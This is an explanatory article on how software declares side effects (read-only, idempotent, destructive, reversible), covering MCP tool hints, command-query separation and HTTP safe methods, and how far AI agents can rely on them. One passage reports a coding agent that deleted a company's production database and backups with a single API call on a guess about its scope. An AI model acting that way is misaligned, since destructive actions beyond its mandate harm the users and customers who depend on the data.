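# Software conventions for declaring side effects, and how far AI agents can rely on them

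## What a side effect is and what a declaration can promise

In programming, a side effect is a change that an operation makes outside the value it returns. An operation that adds two numbers and returns the sum has no side effect, but one that also stores the sum in a database, emails it or charges it to a card does. Programmers usually want to know whether an operation has side effects before they run it, and they have developed conventions for marking the difference. Some function names begin with "get" and others with "delete". Web requests carry a method, such as GET or POST. A service's description may have fields for its effects, some compilers check effects along with types, and many commands accept an option that makes them report what they would do without doing it. Each of these is a declaration, a signal by which an author states an operation's effects.

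AI agents now depend on the same signals. An agent is a system built on a language model that can act for a user as well as write text, and a tool is a function the agent can call. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 public tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Many tools rely on an API (application programming interface), the set of operations that one piece of software offers to others. A web service's API consists of endpoints, each of which pairs one path with one method of HTTP, the protocol for web requests.

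Suppose that an agent has to move a meeting and finds a calendar service it has never used. The service has five operations:

- `GET /events` lists the events.
- `POST /events` creates an event.
- `PUT /events/{id}` replaces an event with a new version.
- `DELETE /events/{id}` deletes an event.
- `sync` has the one-line description "Syncs the calendar".

The agent can tell roughly what four of these do. According to MDN's *HTTP request methods*, a reference page for web developers, GET requests should only retrieve data, while POST often changes something on the server. The fifth is unclear. It might download a fresh copy of the events, upload the user's copy and overwrite changes colleagues have made since, or do one or the other depending on which copy is newer. It might also send invitations.

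### Four properties that come apart

An operation is read-only if it changes nothing its callers care about. That qualification is needed because almost every operation on a server changes something. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* points out that a server may log a read request or count it in its statistics, but the request is still read-only because the client did not ask for any change. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same intended effect as doing it once. It is destructive if it deletes or overwrites something rather than adding to it. It is reversible if someone can undo every effect that matters.

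People often treat these as four ways of saying "harmless" or "dangerous". Five ordinary operations are enough to separate them.

| Operation | Read-only | Idempotent | Destructive | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a record | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing to undo |
| Setting a balance to 100 | No | Yes | Yes: it overwrites the old figure | Only if someone kept the old figure |
| Adding 100 to a balance | No | No | No: the old figure follows by subtraction | Yes, until someone spends the money |
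| Deleting a file that has a backup | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the backup lasts |
| Sending an email | No | No | No: it adds a message | No, once the recipient has it |

The only reliable inference from the table is that a read-only operation is also idempotent. An idempotent operation need not be read-only, since deleting a file twice leaves the same state as deleting it once, but the file is still gone. The last two rows are the most important to remember because they show that being destructive and being irreversible are separate properties. The deletion is destructive but can be reversed, while sending the email destroys nothing but can't be reversed.

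Published work on agents does not use these terms consistently. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls actions "idempotent" if they do not modify the world, such as reading a file, which leaves no word for a deletion that an agent may safely repeat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a field named `destructiveHint` as marking irreversible actions, although the body that maintains the field contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, deliberately choose the wider meaning of "destructive". In their simulated office, each tool has one of four effects (pure, read, write or destructive), and the distinction between write and destructive depends on an action's consequences. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message.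 Idempotence is a separate flag, which is set for moving an event but not for creating one.

Their choice gives the agent a simple rule, which is that it must ask before doing anything destructive. It also obscures the difference between overwriting something and making a change that can't be undone. Moving a calendar event overwrites the old time, so it is destructive in the narrow sense, but anyone who remembers the old time can move the event back. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the harm that agents do when attackers mislead them, rates creating and rescheduling a calendar event as reversible and cancelling one as irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych make the same division but call the two categories write and destructive.

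Reversibility is the hardest of the four to judge from the operation alone, because it depends on circumstances that the operation's author may not control. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever acted must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An agent that saves a copy of a calendar event before deleting it meets the first condition, but the third fails if the service has already sent the guests a cancellation notice.

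Waghmare and Sufi place three weaker grades below exact restoration: actions that someone can compensate for at a bounded cost, actions whose recovery needs a human or an outside process, and actions that nobody can undo. Their experiments show how easily an operation can move from one grade to another. In one, an agent edited a text file, and then a second writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes in all four variants of the test. A merge that compared the versions kept the later work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but stopped and left the file alone when they touched the same line. In another experiment, they closed browser tabs that held unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored plain text fields in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari, and an unsaved rich-text editor came back empty in all three. Whether a user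 can undo the same "close tab" operation therefore depends on the browser and the page.

Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reported that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, with one API call to the cloud provider Railway. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that users who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour window. It also recovered the data, but the agent and its owner could not have reversed the deletion on their own, and before the recovery, customers had arrived at rental firms that could not find their bookings.

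### Three kinds of backing

A declaration's reliability depends on whether it is backed by a name or habit, a metadata field that the author fills in, or a rule that a machine enforces.

A name or habit rests on custom. An agent that sees `list_events` infers that the tool lists events because that is how programmers use the word. HTTP methods usually rest on custom too. A public standard fixes what GET means, but the server's developer decides what code runs when a GET request arrives. Names can mislead even when nobody intended them to. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, SELECT is the keyword for retrieving rows. Waghmare and Sufi warn against trying to allow only reads by accepting every query that begins with SELECT, because such a query may call functions whose effects depend on the server.

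A metadata field is more explicit. The author states in a fixed, machine-readable place that an operation is read-only or destructive, so nobody has to guess from a verb. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to language models, has four such fields. Its maintainers acknowledge that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files, and they write that the fields "aren't enforcement" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When the fields were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The maintainers' answer was to call every field a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

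A mismatch between a tool's fields and its behaviour can also be harmless. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of the hints on 98,291 tools, taken without calling them, and notes that a tool may handle repeated requests more carefully than its fields indicate. An agent that has only the fields cannot take advantage of this.

Enforcement means a check by a compiler, a runtime or a server that stops an operation from breaking its declaration. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime, the software in which an agent's tools execute, that does this. Each tool holds permissions for certain classes of effect, such as reading files in the agent's own folders, and each class has a ceiling on how far anyone can undo its effects. The runtime computes a tool's rating from the weakest ceiling among its classes. The tool's author may rate it as harder to undo than the computed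 result, but if the author rates it as easier, a build that contains the tool does not start. The calendar service could use a simpler check by issuing the agent a credential that permits only reading and refusing every other request made with it. `sync` could then not alter an event through that credential, whatever its description.

Enforcement in this sense constrains the tool. Checks on the agent are separate, though they may use the same declarations. Kovalenko and Redchych have a program replay an agent's calls to see whether it asked before each destructive call and avoided repeating any write whose effect would be duplicated. This catches a careless agent, but it assumes the declarations are correct, so it would miss a wrongly declared tool.

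The declaration also has to reach the model. In their first experiments, Kovalenko and Redchych gave their small models only each tool's name, description and parameters. The models learned to ask for confirmation, but they associated this with particular tool names and did it much less often for tools that were not in their training data. Adding the declared effects to the descriptions helped only a little.

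### Two errors and their costs

An operation can be misclassified in two ways. A false-safe error occurs when an author declares an operation read-only but it changes something, as when the calendar's author marks `sync` as read-only and it overwrites colleagues' changes. A false alarm occurs when an operation only reads, but its author declares that it changes something or the agent assumes so by default. For example, the agent might stop to ask permission for `sync` when it only downloads events.

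A false-safe error can do much more harm than a false alarm. The host, the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls, may let the call through without asking anyone, and nobody looks for a change because nobody expects one. The damage can range from a stray record to a deleted database, and it grows if the agent repeats the call, which it has no reason to avoid if it believes the call only reads data. A false alarm leads to a question, a delay, or the agent going without a piece of information. Each false alarm does little harm, and the agent can foresee the limit of that harm.

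Even approval requests that take little effort to answer add up, however. Waghmare and Sufi took 1,209 recorded runs of an agent on ordinary tasks, with no attack under way, and counted where different policies would have paused for approval. A policy that distinguished reads from writes would have paused 1,895 times, and only 118 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a pause. A policy that asked only about severe actions would have paused 1,087 times, but it would have caught only 9 of the 29 harmful actions they could trace, compared with 18 for the read-write policy. Many of those pauses would have come before real writes, so not all of them are false alarms, but they show that the load is heavy even before false alarms are added. According to Model Context Protocol, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox,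 a closed environment where its mistakes do little damage.

Both errors seem to occur in practice, though the evidence is rough. Waghmare and Sufi compared the MCP hints on 481 tools with their own draft ratings. They had rated 12 tools with a read-only hint as having effects. They had rated another 23 as having none, although the tools' hints, or the protocol's cautious defaults where a hint was missing, indicated some. These disagreements cannot serve as error rates. The ratings were drafted with AI help, and when one of the two researchers reviewed a sample, again with AI help, he agreed with the draft on only 75 of 148 tools. Their strictest grade also covers disclosure, so a tool may have received it for what it reveals.

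A "read-only" operation can still do harm by disclosing data. A request to an outside website, for example, can leave every record unchanged but carry private data in its address. *L3M* accordingly puts reading files outside the agent's own folders in the same tier as irreversible changes. An accurate declaration may also fail to prevent a disaster. The call that wiped the PocketOS database was named `volumeDelete`, so there was no false-safe error. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the agent's later account, in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test copy. A model's explanation of its past behaviour is weak evidence of what went on inside it, but the name clearly showed that the call would delete something without showing how far the deletion would reach.

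An agent's prior for a tool such as `sync` is its estimate, before the first call, of how likely the operation is to change something. Part of that estimate comes from experience of tools in general. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings, 333 of 536 tools, or 62 percent, change nothing outside themselves. Stein, who weighted tools by downloads, found that tools for acting on the world rose from 27 to 65 percent of use between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent that starts from the first figure expects that an unknown tool will probably change nothing, while one that starts from Stein's later figure expects that it probably will change something. The agent then adjusts its estimate based on the tool's declaration, by an amount that depends on what backs the declaration and how often authors who make that kind of declaration get it wrong.

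## Commands and queries: operations that act and operations that answer

In *Object-Oriented Software Construction* (1997), Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, divides the operations on an object (a bundle of data with its own operations) into commands and queries. A command changes the object and returns nothing, while a query returns information about the object and should leave it unchanged. Meyer states the rule informally as "asking a question should not change the answer", and programmers call it command-query separation. A programmer who names one function `list_events` and another `delete_event` is following the same distinction.

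His main reason is that queries that change things make programs hard to reason about. In mathematics, replacing an expression with its value doesn't change the result, a property called referential transparency. Suppose `n` looks like a number but is a function that adds 1 to a hidden counter and returns the new total. With the counter starting at 0 each time, `2 * n` gives 2, but `n + n` gives 3, because the first call returns 1 and the second returns 2. A reader who assumes the two expressions are equal, as they are in ordinary algebra, will misunderstand the program.

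Martin Fowler, in *Command Query Separation* (2005), gives a more practical reason. Programmers can insert queries anywhere in a program and change their order, but they have to be more careful with commands. Likewise, an agent can use true queries to explore an unfamiliar service and can repeat one if the reply gets lost.

### Concrete and abstract changes

Under Meyer's first, strict definition, a function has a concrete side effect if its body assigns a value to one of the object's fields, creates a new object in one, or calls a procedure, which is an operation that returns no value. A simple tool can find all of these by reading the function's body. Meyer doesn't forbid them, because some are harmless. For example, to find the largest number in a list, a function may have to move the list's cursor, which marks the current position, past every element. If it then puts the cursor back,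 nobody can tell that it moved.

What he forbids are abstract side effects. These are concrete side effects that can change the answer to some query that is open to callers. Consider a program that keeps a private copy, or cache, of the user's calendar and fills it on the first read:

```
events_on (day)
    if not loaded then
        store := all events, fetched from the server
        loaded := True
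    return the events in store that fall on day
```

The fields `store` and `loaded` are private, and the server holds 12 events. Before the first call, `store` is empty and `loaded` is false. After it, `store` holds the 12 events and `loaded` is true. Assigning to these fields is a concrete side effect, but a caller who asks for Tuesday's events gets the same list in either state. Meyer describes this with an abstraction function, *a*, which maps each internal state to the thing it represents. If *c*₁ is the state before the call and *c*₂ the state after it, then *c*₁ ≠ *c*₂ but *a*(*c*₁) = *a*(*c*₂). The read obeys the rule because both states represent the same calendar.

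It is easy to break. If the author adds a public query `is_loaded`, the first read changes that query's answer from false to true, and the same two assignments now have an abstract side effect. The breach is less obvious if a colleague adds a thirteenth event at 10:00. A user who first reads the calendar at 11:00 sees 13 events, but a user who already read it at 9:00 still sees 12 at 11:00, because the program never refreshes its copy. The earlier read has therefore changed a later answer. Meyer's own example is a complex number that can store two kinds of coordinates and computes whichever kind a caller asks for. It avoids this problem because only the object's own commands can change the number, and each command marks the coordinates it has not updated as out of date.

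The definition also misses some side effects. A function that emailed the guests whenever someone read an event might not change the answer to any query, in which case it would have no abstract side effect. Meyer can't have wanted to allow this, since elsewhere in the chapter he counts printing a page or sending a message as a side effect even if no object in the program changes. For an agent, the better test is whether the operation is read-only.

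Because harmless and harmful changes can look the same in the code, Meyer leaves the rule to programmers' discipline and thinks a compiler could at most give a warning. Eiffel's code checker gives such a warning, *CA004*, for any function with one of the three kinds of concrete side effect, although according to its documentation some useful designs break the rule without changing anything visible. The calendar's cache would trigger the warning. Fowler likewise thinks languages can't detect queries automatically, because only changes to observable state matter, though compilers for some languages do check functions for side effects.

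### Operations that do both

A stack is a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. Its usual removal operation, `pop`, also returns the item it removes, so it is both a command and a query. Meyer replaces it with a query, `item`, which returns the top item, and a command, `remove`, which discards it. Fowler agrees that this works but finds `pop` so useful that he is "prepared to break" the rule to keep it. Fluent C++'s *Why You Should Separate Commands from Queries* uses `pop` to argue for Meyer's approach. If `pop` removes an item and an error then occurs while the program is copying it to the caller, the item is lost. A caller with separate operations can finish copying the item before removing it.

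Iterators, which step through a collection one item at a time, have the same double role. In Java, `next` returns an item and moves forward, and here Fowler would prefer separate operations. Many C programmers read input with functions such as `getint`, which returns the next number and moves past it, so two calls usually give different answers. In Meyer's version, `advance` moves to the next number and `last_integer` returns that number as many times as the caller asks for it. The drawback is that the file object has to store what it last read. An undated post on the Eiffel site, *Output arguments*, objects that each file carries a last character, a last integer, a last string and so on, which makes programs slower. A commenter disputes the loss of speed.

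Even a random number generator, which is useless if it always returns the same number, can keep commands and queries separate. Meyer treats the numbers as an endless list with a cursor. The command `forth` moves to the next number, and the query `item` returns the current one until the next call to `forth`.

Creating a record raises the opposite problem, because the caller often wants an answer from a command. For example, a service that creates an event usually chooses the event's identifier, and the caller needs that identifier to change the event later. ploeh blog's *CQS versus server generated IDs* (2014) suggests that callers can sometimes ask for the identifier afterwards, but doesn't recommend designing all code this way.

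Sometimes the people who run a system want reading to have a consequence. According to ploeh blog's *Applications and their side effects* (2015), the most common example programmers raise may be audit records, which the law requires in some fields. A stranger example on the same blog is an online exam in which reading a hint affects the student's score. One solution is for the program to call `UnlockHint` first, and for `Read` to fail if the hint is still locked. The effect on the score then comes from an operation whose name at least suggests that something will change.

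### When several programs share an object

The rule is hardest to defend when several programs use the same object at once. Suppose two programs share a printer and a flag that is set while the printer is in use. Each program checks that the flag is clear and then sets it. If both check before either has set the flag, both find it clear and start printing. The standard remedy is an atomic test-and-set, which reads the old value and sets the new one in a single uninterruptible step, so only one program can find the flag clear. Test-and-set is both a query and a command, and splitting it in two, as the rule requires, brings back the error.

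Meyer discusses a similar case, a buffer from which several programs take elements in order. Many programmers want a single operation `get` that returns the oldest element and removes it. *Accessing separate objects*, a section from a draft of his chapter on concurrency, explains that if a program instead reads the element with `item` and then calls `remove`, another program can act between the two calls, so the first may remove a different element from the one it read.

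He still rejects the conclusion that `get` is necessary, because he thinks it confuses exclusive access to an object with the question of whether functions may have side effects. A program that needs two consecutive elements has to call `remove` twice without interruption. Both calls are pure commands, so allowing functions with side effects would not help. Programmers therefore need a way to reserve an object whether or not they follow his rule. In Meyer's design, a routine that receives a shared object as an argument waits until the object is free, then holds it until the routine ends. Separate calls to `item` and `remove` are safe within that routine.

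This is a good answer for programmers whose language can reserve objects, although reservation usually depends on something like test-and-set at a lower level. *Command Query Separation*, an unsigned page on the programmers' wiki C2 Wiki, counters that synchronising from outside the object is error-prone. Meyer partly agrees, since he adds a rule that stops programmers from calling a shared object they have not reserved.

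The answer is much weaker for callers of a web service, who often can't reserve anything. If an agent checks that a meeting room is free and then tries to book it, someone else may book the room in between. A single operation that books the room only if it is free, and reports whether it succeeded, breaks Meyer's rule but is safer than the two calls.

### Separate operations and separate data models

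CQRS (command query responsibility segregation) grew out of command-query separation and is easily confused with it. Meyer's rule applies to individual operations, whereas CQRS is a way of designing a system so that commands work on one data model and queries on another. For example, a calendar service might check new events for clashes in one database and keep a second one, arranged by week, for display. Microsoft's *Introducing the Command Query Responsibility Segregation Pattern* traces the idea to Meyer and advises developers to apply it only to key parts of a system.

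A system can follow either idea without the other. A service with one database can keep all its queries free of side effects, while a service with two can still have a "query" that marks messages as read. With CQRS, the display database can also lag behind, so an agent that creates an event and immediately lists the calendar may miss the event, conclude that the creation failed, and create it again.

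### How the rule survives in names

Fowler thinks that the return type usually distinguishes the two, since queries return something and commands don't. An agent can't use that clue, because nearly every tool call returns a response, if only to confirm that it worked, so the agent has to rely more on names. Programmers commonly begin query names with `get`, `is`, `find` or `list`, and command names with `set`, `add` or `delete`. The same distinction appears in GraphQL, a language for API requests that separates queries from mutations, and in the approved verbs of the PowerShell command line.

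Meyer dislikes the prefix `get`. *Right and wrong* (Meyer, 2022) describes a bank account with a query `balance` and two commands, `deposit` and `withdraw`. In languages such as C++ and Java, making the balance field public also lets other code overwrite it. Programmers therefore hide the field and write a getter, a function that only returns its value. Eiffel can make a field readable without making it writable, so Meyer considers getters useless clutter.

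In this narrow sense, a getter is about as harmless as an operation can be. But programmers also use `get` for functions that search, calculate or fetch data over a network, and C's `getint` and the buffer's `get` both consume what they return. *Coding Guidelines for Prolog* (2009) objects to the "massive overuse" of the prefix in the Java world and would reserve it for information from outside the program's logic, such as input. `get` can therefore mean a harmless read in one community and a removal in another. C2 Wiki suggests that a clear name for an operation that both removes and returns an element would contain the word "and", as in `removeAndReturnLastElement`.

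### How often names mislead

In *Linguistic antipatterns*, Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol (2016) list 17 ways in which names, comments and code can disagree. One is a getter with undocumented behavior beyond returning its field. Their example, `getImageData`, overwrites the stored image data on every call and returns a new object. They would accept a getter that fills its field only when the field is empty, as a cache does.

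They ran a detection program on ten open-source projects written in Java and C++. It flagged 65 of these getters, which was 2.65 percent of the getters it recognised and 0.05 percent of all methods (functions that belong to an object). OpenCV, an image-processing library, contained 36 of them. In an earlier evaluation, about 72 percent of the program's reports were correct across all kinds of mismatch. If that rate holds for getters, about 47 of the 65 are real mismatches.

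In *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Linguistic Antipatterns Affecting APIs*, Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues (2018) ran the same program on 2.4 million methods from 1,642 releases of 75 popular Java libraries. The program found some mismatch in 1.8 percent of the methods. The three kinds below concern the prefixes `get`, `is` and `set`.

| Mismatch | Ten projects | 75 libraries, all releases |
|---|---|---|
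| A `get` method does more than return its field | 65 | 4,160 |
| An `is` method returns something other than true or false | 246 | 6,337 |
| A `set` method returns a value | 641 | 5,680 |

Of the 4,160 getters, 2,680 were public, about 0.7 percent of the 406,000 public getters in the sample. The last row shows that programmers often ignore the part of Meyer's rule that requires commands to return nothing. This is usually harmless, since many `set` methods return the object itself so that programmers can chain calls.

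None of these figures is a rate of false-safe errors. The detector looks for getters with extra statements, but those statements may only check or convert a value. *IDEAL* (2021), a later tool for appraising names, flags a getter if, among other conditions, its body contains a conditional statement such as an `if`, so it could flag the harmless cache and miss a getter that increases a counter on every call. Both tools also check only getters that share a name with a stored field, which leaves out many functions that fetch data from a server.

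A `get` method that returns nothing is more suspicious, because callers can only be using it for its side effects. Aghajani and colleagues counted 1,147 of these. *Method Names in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) gives the example of `get_prediction`, which has no return statement. The paper also describes the opposite problem, a function that only retrieves data but has the verb "play" in its name. An agent might needlessly avoid calling it so as not to start an audio recording.

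Misleading names seem to do little measurable harm to human programmers. Aghajani and colleagues studied the first time each of about 14,700 projects used a library method. Changes that introduced a method with a mismatch also introduced a bug in 4.5 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent for methods without one. The researchers then read the cases behind the strongest statistical links and found no strong evidence that the names had caused the bugs. Getters that do too much were not among those links. These results are only partly reassuring for agents. Programmers can read documentation and test their code before anyone depends on it, and 84 percent of the library methods that these projects used had documentation comments, compared with 46 percent of all public methods. An agent that sees only a name and calls the operation on live data has no documentation to read and no chance to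 test first.

### What a stranger can infer from `getEvents`

An agent that finds `getEvents` in an undocumented calendar service can reasonably expect the call to return a list of events and leave the calendar's contents unchanged. Programmers use the `get` prefix this way often enough for it to be good evidence. But the agent can't use the measured rates of 0.7 and 2.65 percent to estimate how likely an exception is, because they come from a different kind of getter and don't measure changes of state. It also can't infer from the name whether the call marks invitations as seen, records who looked, costs money or returns an old copy.

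The agent also has to know what the events are. In a calendar they are appointments, and reading them leaves them in place. In a messaging system they may be notices that wait in a queue until a program collects them, and `getEvents` may remove them as it returns them, like the `get` on Meyer's buffer. An agent that called it once just to look would then leave nothing for the program that needed the notices. The names of neighbouring operations can help. If the service also has an operation such as `acknowledgeEvent` or `removeEvent`, `getEvents` probably doesn't remove anything.

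## Safe methods in HTTP: what GET promises

Unlike the prefix `get`, the HTTP method GET has a single published meaning, defined in RFC 9110, the HTTP standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) issued in June 2022. Under the standard, a method should mean the same thing for every resource, which is anything a web address identifies, such as a calendar or a single event. The owner of each resource decides only which methods to allow. An agent using an unfamiliar calendar service therefore knows what `GET /events` is supposed to do before it reads any documentation.

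### Section 9.2.1, clause by clause

An HTTP method is safe if its "defined semantics are essentially read-only". "Defined" means that safety depends on how the method is specified, not on the code behind an address. If a developer writes an endpoint `GET /events/7/delete` that deletes an event, GET is still a safe method, and the endpoint is a false-safe error. "Essentially" leaves room for small changes.

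Under the section's definition, a client using a safe method does not request or expect any change of state on the origin server (the server that holds the resource, as opposed to caches along the way). Reasonable use of a safe method is also not expected to cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on that server. "Reasonable use" leaves some responsibility with the client, so an agent that requests the same page a thousand times a second can't rely on this expectation if the server fails.

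The specification allows a developer to attach side effects, even harmful ones, to a safe request, but the client did not request them and "cannot be held accountable" for them. For example, servers may log every request, even though the log may fill the disk and bring the server down. Clicking a web advertisement also sends a safe request, which often charges the advertiser. The person who clicked only asked to see a page, and the charge follows from the advertiser's own arrangement.

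GET's promise therefore covers only what the client asks for, not everything the server does. Meyer's rule is stricter because it limits what a query may change, regardless of the caller's intent.

RFC 2068, an earlier HTTP standard, states more openly that nobody can ensure that a server has no side effects when it handles a GET request, and adds that some dynamic resources "consider that a feature" (reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*). In a later discussion of the standard, Nordstrom (2009) said that GET and HEAD requests shouldn't have side effects but often do, and that this was beside the point.

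Under the accountability clause, if an agent sends a GET request that looks harmless and it deletes an event, the developer is at fault, but the event is still gone. This excuse applies only if the client didn't ask for the change. An agent that has read in the documentation that `GET /events/7/delete` deletes event 7, and then sends that request, has asked for the deletion and can't use the GET method as an excuse.

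RFC 9110 defines four safe methods, and the IETF added a fifth in 2026:

- GET retrieves the current content of a resource.
- HEAD does the same but returns only the headers, the lines of information about the content. Programs use it to test links.
- OPTIONS asks which ways of communicating a resource supports.
- TRACE asks the server to send the request back, as a test of the connection.
- QUERY sends a question in the body of the request.

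Programs can look up other methods in IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list, which gives a "yes" or "no" under "Safe" for each method. COPY, for example, is listed as "no".

The last clause deals with addresses that contain an action. A calendar site might use `/event?id=7&do=view` to show an event and `/event?id=7&do=delete` to delete it. If a page presents both as ordinary links, following either one sends a GET request, even though the second deletes the event. The standard makes the site's owner responsible for preventing this. If an address is meant to perform an unsafe action, the owner "MUST disable or disallow that action" for safe methods. In these standards, a capitalised MUST marks an absolute requirement. But nothing in the protocol checks that sites comply, and a site that doesn't will work normally until a program follows all its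 links and deletes the events.

### Five hard cases

Under these clauses, the owner must prevent GET requests from making changes that are the purpose of a link. The server may still make incidental changes, and the client isn't to blame for them.

An unsubscribe link that takes effect as soon as someone opens it breaks GET's promise of safety, because the address exists to remove the reader from a mailing list. A request to that address doesn't always come from a reader who wants to be removed. A mail scanner that opens every link to check for malware sends the same request, and the server may be unable to tell the two apart. As thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* explains for beginners, links send GET requests, while forms can send POST. The usual fix is therefore to have the link open a page with a button that sends a POST request to remove the reader.

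A logout link breaks the rule in the same way but does less harm, since the user can log in again. It causes more trouble for an agent that explores a site by following every link, because the agent may log itself out halfway through and mistake the login page for the site's content.

Links that work only once are harder to judge. An emailed login link is meant to change something: it creates a session and uses up its token, the secret code in the address. It should therefore open a page with a button. Now suppose a colleague shares a password through a service that shows a message once and then erases it. GET seems defensible here under the standard's wording, because the recipient asks only to read the message and the erasure is the service's own precaution. But the operation is not read-only, and the erasure matters a great deal to the recipient, especially if an agent opened the link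 first to see what it was. HEAD could be worse. A server that runs the same code for HEAD as for GET, but leaves out the content, would erase the message without showing it to anyone.

Generating a large report changes no records, but it may occupy the database for ten minutes. GET is a reasonable method for it if people ask for the report once a month. If an agent requests one for each of 500 customers, the requests may well impose the unusual burden that the definition rules out, and they are hard to call reasonable use. A developer can avoid the problem by having a POST request start the report and a GET request collect the result. Services that charge for each read raise a similar problem. In the advertising example somebody else pays, but here the caller pays and presumably cares about the charge.

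A request for a stored password or access key is a proper use of GET because it changes nothing on the server. Section 9.2.1 of RFC 9110 deals with changes and burdens and does not mention confidentiality, so an agent cannot tell from the label "safe" whether it should have the response or where it may send it. Elsewhere, RFC 9110 warns that a form using GET may put sensitive data into the address, and suggests POST as an alternative.

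### Who already depends on the promise

The standard says it distinguishes safe methods from unsafe ones so that crawlers and prefetchers can work without fear of causing harm. A crawler, such as a search engine's, follows links to find pages without a human checking each link first, so its operators have to assume that opening a link changes nothing important. But crawlers also send unsafe requests. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, Google's crawlers send GET, POST, HEAD, OPTIONS, PUT, PATCH and DELETE. The last five make up less than 1.5 percent of requests and come from scripts that run when the crawler displays a page. If a page sends a DELETE request when it loads, the site could therefore receive that request from a crawler.

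Relying on GET to be safe is riskier for a link prefetcher than for a crawler. A prefetcher loads pages that the user may want next, so that they appear at once if the user clicks. It often runs in the user's own browser, where the user is logged in, so its request to a link that deletes something may succeed where an anonymous crawler's would fail. The deletion may then happen even if the user never meant to click the link.

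A cache also depends on the promise, because it prevents some requests from reaching the server. It keeps a copy of the response to a GET request and may use it to answer the next one, unless the server has forbidden this. This is harmless if the request was only a read. But if a cache answers a second person's `GET /unsubscribe`, that person sees a confirmation page and stays on the list. Attaching a side effect to GET can therefore lead to missed actions as well as unwanted ones. The standard forbids a cache from answering one POST request with the stored response to another, because the second might be meant to change something.

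Browsers also use the distinction to decide when to send cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser, often to show that the user is logged in, and the browser attaches it to later requests to that site. In a cross-site request forgery attack, one site makes the browser send a request to another site, which takes the request for the user's own because the user's cookie is attached. IETF's *Cookies* (2025), the revised cookie specification, describes an attribute called SameSite that limits such attacks. The IESG (2025), the body that approves IETF standards, approved the specification on December 2, 2025.

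With the setting `SameSite=Lax`, the browser attaches a cookie to a request from another site only if the request uses a safe method and is a top-level navigation, meaning that it changes the page the user is looking at.

| What the hostile page does | Lax cookie sent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Links to `GET /events` | Yes, if the user clicks | Top-level navigation with a safe method |
| Submits a hidden form to `POST /events` | No | POST is not a safe method |
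| Loads `GET /events` as an image | No | The user's page does not change |
| Links to `GET /event?id=7&do=delete` | Yes, if the user clicks | The browser looks at the method, not the action |

In the second row, the calendar receives the request without the cookie and treats the sender as not logged in. In the last row, it receives a valid login and deletes the event. The browser's only enforcement is to withhold the cookie for some methods, and it never checks what the server does. An agent that browses while logged in as the user has the same limited protection. This limit matters most when the agent follows links from pages it has no reason to trust.

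Many sites never set the SameSite attribute, so the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, proposed treating their cookies as Lax by default. This caused trouble for some logins, which end with a cross-site POST request that needs a cookie created moments earlier. The IETF's cookie specification therefore describes a weaker mode, presented as a temporary measure, that sends recently created cookies with unsafe top-level requests. Even browsers that block third-party cookies, a separate privacy feature, can still attach cookies to a cross-site POST that opens a new page, as a W3C document on cookies explains.

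The same specification suggests that a site could use two cookies, one for reading and one for writing, and withhold the writing cookie from all cross-site requests. Without that cookie, the user would have to log in again before any "non-idempotent" action. The term is a mistake, or at least a risky choice, because deleting an event is idempotent. A developer who followed the wording literally would leave deletions unguarded, whereas "unsafe" would have covered them.

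Under RFC 9110, a user agent (a program that sends requests for a person) should distinguish safe from unsafe methods when it presents possible actions, so that the user can learn of an unsafe action before it happens. The distinction also lets the program restrict automated use of unsafe methods while it processes content it may not trust. This advice applies directly to the host of an AI agent. An agent that reads strangers' emails and web pages is processing such content most of the time.

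### Why so many reads use POST

An agent can't turn the rule around and infer that a POST request changes something. POST asks the server to process the enclosed data in whatever way the resource defines, and that may be a search. In the new standard for QUERY, Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, list four reasons why developers avoid GET for long questions:

- The question has to fit in the address, and senders often can't know the length limit, because a request may pass through several unrelated systems. HTTP's standard recommends that they all support at least 8,000 octets (bytes).
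- Some kinds of data take up much more room once a program has encoded them for an address.
- Systems are more likely to log addresses than request bodies, and addresses can also end up in bookmarks.
- Every combination of search terms becomes a separate resource with its own address.

Putting the question in the body of a GET request doesn't solve this. A GET body has no generally defined meaning, and some servers reject such requests because attackers can use them to smuggle in a second request.

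Developers therefore send the query by POST, and the method no longer shows outsiders that the request is a read. If the calendar service has an endpoint `POST /events/search`, a host that asks for approval before every POST request will ask unnecessarily each time the agent searches. Caches and automatic retry software can't tell from the method that the request is a read either.

The IETF's *The Safe Response Header Field* (1998) defined a header that let a server indicate that a request, particularly a POST, was safe to repeat. The client received this header only after sending the request once, which would be too late for an agent deciding whether to send it at all. The IETF gave the document "Historic" status in December 2021.

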